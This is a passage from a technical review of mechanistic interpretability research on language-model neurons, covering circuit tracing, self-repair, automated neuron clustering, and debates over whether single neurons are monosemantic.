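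A source can also affect a target through neurons in the layers between them. Suppose the source in the example supplies 1.2 directly but also activates a middle neuron that lowers the target by 0.7. Its total effect is then 0.5, and the flow falls from 0.2 to about 0.08.

An ordinary backward pass follows every path from the source neuron to the target neuron and gives the total effect. To get the direct effect, the researchers stopped the gradients at the MLP layers in between, treating the outputs of those layers as constants. A path through a neuron in one of those layers still appears in the graph as two connections, from source to middle and from middle to target. If the graph used total effects, it would count this path more than once.

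Paths through attention still count as direct, so a neuron at the position of "Dallas" can connect directly to a neuron at the end of the prompt.

The researchers tested the connections on the agreement sentences. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the connections between them with the largest flow. They also dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing connections. Direct effects gave better circuits than total effects or integrated gradients, reaching over 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 connections.

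The paper describes this as 10 per cent of the candidates, but its figures give 20 per cent. A thousand neurons form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, which matches the paper's maximum of 500,000 candidates. The 10 per cent would be right if every pair counted twice, once in each direction, but signals between neurons run only one way. The description also leaves unclear whether the test cut the discarded connections themselves or only ablated the neurons that had lost theirs. Ablating only the neurons would provide little evidence about whether any particular connection is real.

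### The Dallas circuit

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | The researchers' notes on some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | One is specific to English, one multilingual, one about Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | One is about statehood, one has a broader meaning |
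| Dallas | 2 | One is mainly about Houston, the other about various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | None |
| Say a capital | 4 | All four descriptions mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | One is about words ending in "un" |

They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a single factor between −4 and 4, and looked at the model's top answer. The answer changed for every group except "state", and each change fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. This is fairly good evidence for an intermediate step, because the group's two neurons affect which state the answer belongs to but not what kind of answer it is.

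Steering the "state" neurons changed nothing, possibly because the words "capital" and "Dallas" are enough to produce "Austin" even if the model loses information about the word "state". Some of the other 234 neurons may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the steering.

The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group is L23/N8079, whose negative pole is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. To test whether it has the same role elsewhere, the researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this type. On most of them, scaling this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

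Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. It shows that the state is available as an answer when the capital isn't, but that would also be true if the model associated Dallas directly with Austin and separately encoded the fact that Dallas is in Texas. To rule out this explanation, one has to change the model's representation of the state and see whether the capital changes to match.

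### The same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had already done this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They consider neurons typically polysemantic, so they used the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network trained to approximate what the MLPs do with more interpretable units, called features. Theirs had 30 million features. As with SAEs, the graph contains error terms for what the approximation misses.

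The researchers again grouped the features by hand, into groups including "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then inhibited each group in the original model and measured the effect on the other groups and on the answer. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". These results support individual links in the chain. The steering tests on Llama's six groups measured only the effect on the final answer, so they give weaker evidence about how the groups are connected.

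For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from a question about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and inhibited the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model only has a direct association between Dallas and Austin. They conclude that the model reasons in two steps but also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Arora and colleagues call it striking that Llama's neurons fall into the same categories. This is less surprising because they knew the categories from the earlier study and selected 23 of the 257 neurons because their descriptions seemed meaningful. The results show that one can find neurons for each category without training a transcoder and that most of these groups affect the answer as expected, but not that the six categories cover most of what the 257 neurons do.

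The feature-based method has a similar selection problem. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful cases. They say that even in those cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Neurons and mechanisms outside the trace

Before tracing, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons, between layers 2 and 23, that appeared in every dataset and at many positions. These neurons are always active, so they easily rank highly when there is no matched prompt. Removing them makes the graph easier to read, but the graph then can't show whether any of them varies in strength with the question.

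Because RelP freezes the attention weights, the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas" rather than another word. The graphs for Claude also take the attention patterns as given. In a question about a city and its state, finding the right word to attend to may be a large part of what the model must do to answer.

Hand selection is easier to avoid when the prompts have known labels, because the labels determine which neurons to look at and nobody has to decide whether a description sounds relevant. In a separate experiment, the researchers traced 10,000 addition problems and used AUROC to measure how well each neuron's attribution score separated sums with a particular last digit from the rest. For every digit from 0 to 9, they found a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Labels help less with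 intermediate steps that the researchers haven't thought of.

### Self-repair

When an ablation changes little, the ablated neurons may be unimportant, or the rest of the model may have compensated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer could make another one compensate. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads as

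$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing the head should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model even did better without the head. They estimate that perhaps 30 per cent of it comes from the normalisation. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it,

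$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

A small change in the divisor can matter because it rescales the whole logit. With a logit of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so removing the neuron lowers the logit by only 0.21. RelP holds the divisor constant, so its trace would score a neuron with this direct effect at 0.5 rather than 0.21.

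Some of the remaining self-repair comes from small sets of "erasure" neurons, which normally counteract what an earlier component writes and have less to counteract when that component is removed. These neurons vary between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They studied four models that had to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then changed these core neurons by degrees and measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ leaves a core neuron at its normal activation, $\lambda = -1$ gives it the activation from the opposite version of the statement, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between.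 They claim that a later neuron's contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A neuron with a negative γ is a counterweight. If its own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, it contributes −0.3 in the normal model, which works against the right verdict. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes 0.2. An ablation study would report this increase of 0.5 as compensation, even though the neuron follows the same rule in both cases.

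Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between reasonably well. Each model's average $R^2$-type score was between 0.65 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction. However, the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be much rarer among other neurons. Almost any smooth response also looks fairly straight over a short range, as Ahmad and colleagues partly concede. The results are good evidence that neurons don't switch on suddenly when a signal disappears, at least on this task, but they don't establish that all self-repair works this way.

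Nobody has shown that self-repair explains the result for the "state" neurons. One could test this by steering them again while holding all later neurons at their original activations. If the answer then changed, self-repair would be the likely explanation for the original result.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Reading 257 neurons for each question isn't practical, and the choice of 23 depended on the researchers' judgement. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, automates both the grouping and the descriptions. It first gives every neuron in a circuit two profiles. The input profile lists how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile lists how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits.

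These profiles cover effects that a list of top examples can miss. In a sample of Llama's neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect predictions much later in the text. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position. The profiles leave out the marker at the start of the text, which received most of the attribution in later layers.

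To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. If the output similarity is −0.8 instead, the result is 0. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore tend to end up in different clusters. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with about 10 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering method. The researchers still choose the number of clusters by hand.

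Language models then describe each cluster's profiles, and a simulator scores the descriptions as in the earlier work on single neurons. On eight groups assembled by hand for the Dallas question, automatic descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77 and an expert's scored 0.78. For the outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The automatic method may have had an advantage, because it had 20 attempts per description and the same language model both wrote and scored the output descriptions.

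Run on the whole set of capital questions, ADAG found clusters with clear effects. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. The table shows the top answer to three questions after the researchers set a whole cluster to zero:

| Cluster set to zero | Texas | California | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | California, 87.1% | Georgia, 96.5% |
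| The cluster labelled with that state | Austin, 52.7% | Sacramento, 89.1% | Georgia, 75.8% |
| "State name bias" | Austin, 94.1% | Sacramento, 74.2% | Atlanta, 43.6% |

The first cluster behaves much like neuron L23/N8079, and removing it makes the model name the state. The other clusters have less consistent effects. Removing the Texas cluster almost halves the probability of "Austin" and raises "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent, but removing the California cluster has little effect on "Sacramento". On the Georgia question, the model usually answers with the state, and removing the "state name bias" cluster corrects this, as its label suggests. Most of the 64 clusters hardly affect the answer.

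The labels are less reliable than the clusters. The paper's appendix labels cluster 8 "not[factual city answers]" in one place and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another, where "not" means the neurons suppress such answers. The two labels imply quite different effects on a question about Texas.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about "ridiculous" earlier advice, has five pills left over and is in a hurry. The researchers traced more than 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters, and generated 50 answers for each change to a cluster. Without any change, 28 per cent of the answers were harmful:

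| Cluster label | Neurons | Harmful answers with cluster at zero | Harmful answers with cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

Differences among the variants are also consistent with the effects of the first two clusters. Variants that activated the "safety redirect" cluster more strongly tended to produce fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70), while those that activated the "ridiculous" cluster more strongly tended to produce more (0.71). Removing the "safety redirect" cluster also did some more general damage, raising the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 per cent.

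Setting the last two clusters to zero had the opposite effect from what their labels suggest. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice.

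## Goodfire's audits of whether a neuron has one job

Giving neurons a label such as "unsafe pill advice framing" assumes that they have a job that can be described in a few words. Many interpretability researchers have long thought that single neurons usually don't have such a job. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its evidence and that most neurons in modern language models do have one main job. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements on one modern language model.

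Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability products and also produced the second paper. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The company would gain if people believed that models are easy to understand, and the essay hasn't been peer reviewed. But Cammarata also co-wrote some of the papers that made interpreting single neurons look hopeless, so he is largely arguing against his own earlier work.

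### The case for polysemantic neurons

The standard example of a neuron with more than one job is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to an earlier paper quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. An observer can't tell from this neuron's activation alone whether the image shows a cat or a car, and a later layer can distinguish the two only if it also takes input from other neurons.

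Neurons in other image models look just as mixed. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one ResNet50 neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the most important neurons in AlexNet, an older model, with the most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret.

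Language models seemed no better. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains that this score meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

Superposition may explain why one neuron responds to unrelated things. A network with too few neurons can use the same one for cats and cars because they rarely appear together, but many other pairs would have worked nearly as well. Knowing that a neuron responds to cats therefore doesn't help anyone guess what else it responds to, which is why many researchers study SAE units instead.

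Polysemanticity is different from superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on the distinction. Superposition in neurons implies that some neurons are polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network with 100 features and 100 neurons could give each feature its own direction without aligning those directions with the neurons. Every neuron would then look polysemantic, even though no two features interfered with each other.

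*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* goes further and attributes polysemanticity simply to the freedom to choose a basis. That can't be the whole explanation for MLP neurons, because the nonlinearity makes their basis privileged.

### The cat-and-car neuron as a V detector

Cammarata looked again for one thing that the images activating 4e:55 had in common, and his answer was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists other pointed things that activate the neuron, such as a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and says that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

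A link like this can be easy to miss in a list of nouns. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated but all come from Italy.

But people are good at finding links after the fact, so a unifying description should also predict something new. The Italian neuron should fire on espresso machines and not on German cars. For 4e:55, the pool table and the bullet train are useful tests because they are V-shaped but aren't cats or cars. Testing cats and cars with no visible V, such as a car photographed from the side, would be just as useful. If the neuron fires on those as well, it isn't only a V detector.

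Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron detects only V shapes. It explains why one neuron detects both cats and cars, which he needs to dispute superposition. But the neuron is still ambiguous, because a later layer needs other neurons to tell a cat from a car.

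The other classic evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a vision model was misinterpreted. That doesn't affect the evidence from language models, such as the three Pythia neurons that identify "social security" only when their activations are added together.

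### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron adds responses close to the ones it already has. One language-model neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

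Both theories allow a neuron to respond to very different things, but they differ on which things. Under superposition, the network benefits from combining features that rarely occur together. Under recursive generalisation, each new response has some connection with an older one, so studying part of what a neuron does helps to predict the rest. Researchers can test this by following neurons through training. Cammarata did so for the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1, and saw them develop new responses that were reasonable extensions of their older ones.

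He also claims that the original model's late layers were hard to interpret because of poor architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in a model with the same size and training data but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. He trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version uses one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific kinds.

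Theory gives some reason to expect the opposite. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about sparse data, the best code has one concept per neuron if there are enough neurons, and spreads concepts over several neurons if there are too few. Small versions of InceptionV1 were presumably short of neurons, yet Cammarata saw them merge similar things instead of mixing unrelated ones. This is fairly good evidence about image classifiers, but it may not carry over to language models. A classifier's last layer can line up with the labels it has to predict, while a language model has no such obvious set of categories because it has to predict almost anything people write.

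### How Cammarata judged "one main job"

The essay includes results from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

These figures depend on the auditors' judgement. In a footnote, Cammarata explains that the share changes with a neuron's depth, how far one looks into its weak activations, and what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Cammarata treats these weak responses as offshoots of one job.

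He is also somewhat against using the same activation cut-off for every neuron, because he thinks each neuron's natural range is informative. Choosing a cut-off for each neuron is reasonable when studying one neuron, but it makes a percentage over many neurons hard to reproduce. He seems to partly agree, writing that he doesn't think a single score is very important and that he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

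He adds that in sets he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, though the samples were small. This is a lower standard than the one behind the 90 per cent figure. The "iy" neuron meets it, for example, even though it responds to two things with no letters in common.

According to IBTimes UK, Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Cammarata and Nanda could agree on every text that activates the "iy" neuron and still disagree about whether it has one job. It also matters in practice, because someone who sees the label "do it yourself" in a circuit needs to know that the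 neuron may be responding to a spelling.

Stricter definitions also have problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and allows for concepts that have no natural description in human terms, so a rater who sees no link between two responses can't conclude that there is none. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses two networks that each take two numbers as input to illustrate another problem. One looks monosemantic because each of its neurons responds to one of the numbers, and the other looks polysemantic because its neurons mix them. When the same inputs are described with axes rotated by 45 degrees, the first network looks polysemantic and the second looks monosemantic.

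Poor tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs, but it was often detecting that "boat" was about to come. The auditing tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says that apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be something like this.

An auditor who expects a link between a neuron's top examples may keep looking until they find one. To test for this, the top examples of two unrelated neurons could be mixed and given to the auditors as if they came from one. If the auditors reported a single main job for half of these mixtures, the 90 per cent figure would be much weaker evidence that neurons have one main job.

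### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

Cammarata contrasts the 90 per cent with the result of the project he started at OpenAI in 2023, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. By the most generous measure, that project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The two audits differ in nearly every respect, so their figures are not directly comparable. He has since gone back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, and Hindustan Times reports that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

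| Year | Model | What the audit counted | Standard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | Most generous measure of interpretability | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, possibly with offshoots | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL's weights haven't changed since 2019, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent comes entirely from better tools and a different standard. The table doesn't show how much each contributed. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, much smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as a main meaning.

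Different standards probably explain much of the difference in results. In the 2023 project, a description had to predict a neuron's activations token by token, so a neuron with one clear meaning could still fail. A neuron passes far more easily when the test is whether its examples share a theme.

The rise from 70 to 90 per cent may reflect a better model, but the second audit also counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A gated neuron whose poles each do a different thing has two jobs, but this audit counts it as two poles with one job each. Neuron 12056 in the agreement circuit might be an example, with English plural subjects at one pole and Spanish and Portuguese verb forms at the other. Describing the poles separately is sensible, but the share of neurons with a single job must be lower than the share of poles with one, unless a neuron's two poles usually have related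 jobs.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

The companion paper avoids some of these problems by starting with the model's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, an MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that is active on every token.

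In each layer and at each token, the researchers kept the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. The routed experts that handle a token have 4,096 neurons in total, of which the researchers kept 320, or 7.8 per cent. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, it would rise by 0.058 nats, which would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6 per cent.

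The set of 320 neurons changes from token to token, because a neuron that is among the weakest on one token may be the strongest on the next. The method therefore doesn't remove the other 92.2 per cent from the model.

Many weak activations could have a large combined effect. If each of the other 3,776 neurons adds a vector of length 0.05 to the layer's output, in unrelated directions, the sum has a length of about $0.05 \times \sqrt{3776}$, or 3.1, as much as one strongly active neuron might add. The small rise in loss suggests that the model doesn't depend heavily on this combined effect, at least on average.

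Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This matters to the dispute because a neuron's strongest examples are usually its most coherent ones. If the model mainly uses strong activations, a description of those covers most of the neuron's influence.

But an average can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. The name suggests that the gate and up inputs are both negative, which makes the activation positive but usually small. With an up input of −2, for example, it can't exceed 0.56. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations would discard most of these, and a list of a neuron's top examples would rarely include one.

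This fits the results on Wasserstein neurons, whose negative gate inputs Llama's grammatical agreement depends on. Weak or negative values can matter a great deal for one ability while barely affecting the average loss, so someone studying what a neuron does for reasoning or grammar can't safely ignore them.

### A smaller share but a larger number

All of these sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

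The required share fell with size in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about 20 times as high:

| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
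|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100x | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5x |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23x | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1x |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7x | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3x |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4x | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4x |

These results show that explaining everything a large model does at one token means accounting for hundreds of thousands of neurons. The agreement circuits had about 200 because they covered only the choice between two forms of a verb. The results don't show that neurons have more than one job, since a model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each had a clear function.

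Setting the budget at 2.9 per cent of the loss may exaggerate the rise somewhat, because larger models usually have a lower loss and so get a smaller budget. The budget is 0.087 nats for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 nats for a model with a loss of 2. The larger model therefore has to stay closer to its original predictions, which probably requires more neurons.

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and didn't include it in their percentage. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. If the shared expert has 512 neurons, for example, the share is (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together is more efficient, and the model then needs 12 per cent to stay within the same loss. That is still sparse, and well below the 21.5 per cent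 for the largest Gemma.

The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. For example, an expert that receives mostly punctuation contains neurons that can fire on little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers sorted the same tokens into groups with k-means instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens. The researchers haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not apply there.

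### From meanings to modes

*The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as writing that monosemanticity is "almost the wrong question". He now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as controls on what passes through the network. Tigges and colleagues turn this idea into a method by asking what a neuron computes in its circuits and treating the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

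For a strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output. This small network around the neuron is a subcircuit. They then cluster the subcircuits from many texts, and each cluster is a mode. A made-up neuron that fires on the word "turkey" shows the idea:

| Text | Neurons that drive it | Neurons that use it | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flew to Turkey" | Travel | Countries | 1 |
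| "the president of Turkey" | Politics, countries | Countries | 1 |
| "roast turkey" | Cooking | Food | 2 |

All three texts contain the same word, but the model uses the neuron in two ways. Conversely, two texts that look unrelated to a reader can belong to one mode because the same neurons are involved in both.

Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with far more causal importance than the others. Neurons with more than one important mode have only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, a more cautious position than the essay's title suggests. Their approach partly answers Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, because it uses neurons in the circuit to help determine what belongs together, rather than relying on a reader's sense of what is related.

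The number of modes still depends on how finely one clusters. In the table, a stricter threshold could separate travel from politics and give the "turkey" neuron three modes. The paper includes baselines with random directions, and this comparison is essential. A random direction combines many neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to have a clear function. If clustering found just as few modes for random directions, the low count would be due to the method rather than the neurons.

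One of Goodfire's examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "Tornado". The two words end in the same letters, so this could be generalisation from spelling, like "iy" and "diy". Colorado also has tornadoes, so the link may instead be about meaning. Testing the neuron on "avocado" and "hurricane" would help separate the two explanations.

The rare mode also shows a limit of measuring average causal importance, because a mode that accounts for 1 in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations contributes very little to the average. A random sample of 100 strong activations would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires about 3,000. Missing "Tornado" is harmless, but rare modes may matter most to someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour.

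### Testing the descriptions

The final part of the paper tests whether short descriptions predict what neurons do. AI agents run experiments on a neuron, write a description, and pass it to a separate model. Tigges and colleagues report results for three tasks:

- Detection: the model predicts whether the neuron fires in a passage, and is right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative is random text.
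- Simulation: the model predicts the neuron's activation at each token where it fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the true activations recovers 73 per cent of the damage that ablating the neuron causes, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- Input synthesis: the model writes new text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

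Detection is the easiest of these and, like the scores from 2023, barely penalises a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado but is described as responding to "US states", and 2 per cent of random passages mention a state. With equal numbers of activating and random passages, predictions based on that description would be right 99 per cent of the time. A stricter test like Huang and colleagues', with passages about Ohio and Texas, would reveal the error.

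The simulation result is much more informative because it measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the rest of the model depends on. However, the 73 per cent is a share of the maximum recoverable loss. For example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this is recoverable, a score of 73 per cent means recovering 0.0058, or 58 per cent of the increase. The test also covers only strong activations.

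Input synthesis is good evidence that a description captures something real about the neuron, since new text written from a wrong description would be unlikely to activate the neuron more strongly than every example in 10 billion tokens. But it tests only the neuron's strongest response, so a description that mentioned Colorado and left out "Tornado" could easily pass.

How good these results look also depends on how neurons compare with learned dictionaries, such as SAEs and transcoders, which automated scores have usually favoured. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that a model's strongest neuron activations explain most of its computation and are about as interpretable as transcoder features. Many of those features are copies of single neurons. The rest vary between training runs of the transcoder, which is a reason to doubt them, but they also represent many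 interpretable concepts that the neurons don't.

### Complete accounts

Nanda's second objection would apply even if every description were correct. Hindustan Times reports that he worries people can understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a very different function when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them all, and a dangerous combination might involve more than two. According to Head Topics, he also argues that a full understanding must explain how neurons connect into circuits.

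Another Goodfire project looks for such combinations without deciding in advance what they should do. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran 10 million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and found the neurons with the highest attribution scores for each prompt. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to find groups, which they call communities.

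One community has six neurons in six different layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts that end in "an". They measured how far the predictions moved with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they move apart:

| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
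| Remove everything except four neurons that are nearly always active | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers account for almost all of the layers' effect on this task. Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because the remaining neurons then push the prediction towards words that don't fit.

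Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, so ablating neurons one at a time would have missed them all. Shilov and colleagues describe the group as mostly a redundant vote, in which the damage begins only when several neurons are missing. Several neurons can therefore share a job, even if each neuron has only one.

The method found thousands of communities, for tasks such as closing brackets, copying a name from earlier in the text, and multiplying. But communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one of the 30 layers searched on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts. They explained at least four layers on 8.7 per cent and at least twelve on 3.3 per cent. The attribution scores and clustering may have missed some communities. Shilov and colleagues also think some of the unexplained prompts may involve computations that no small group of neurons carries out.

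## How neurons contribute to recalling a fact

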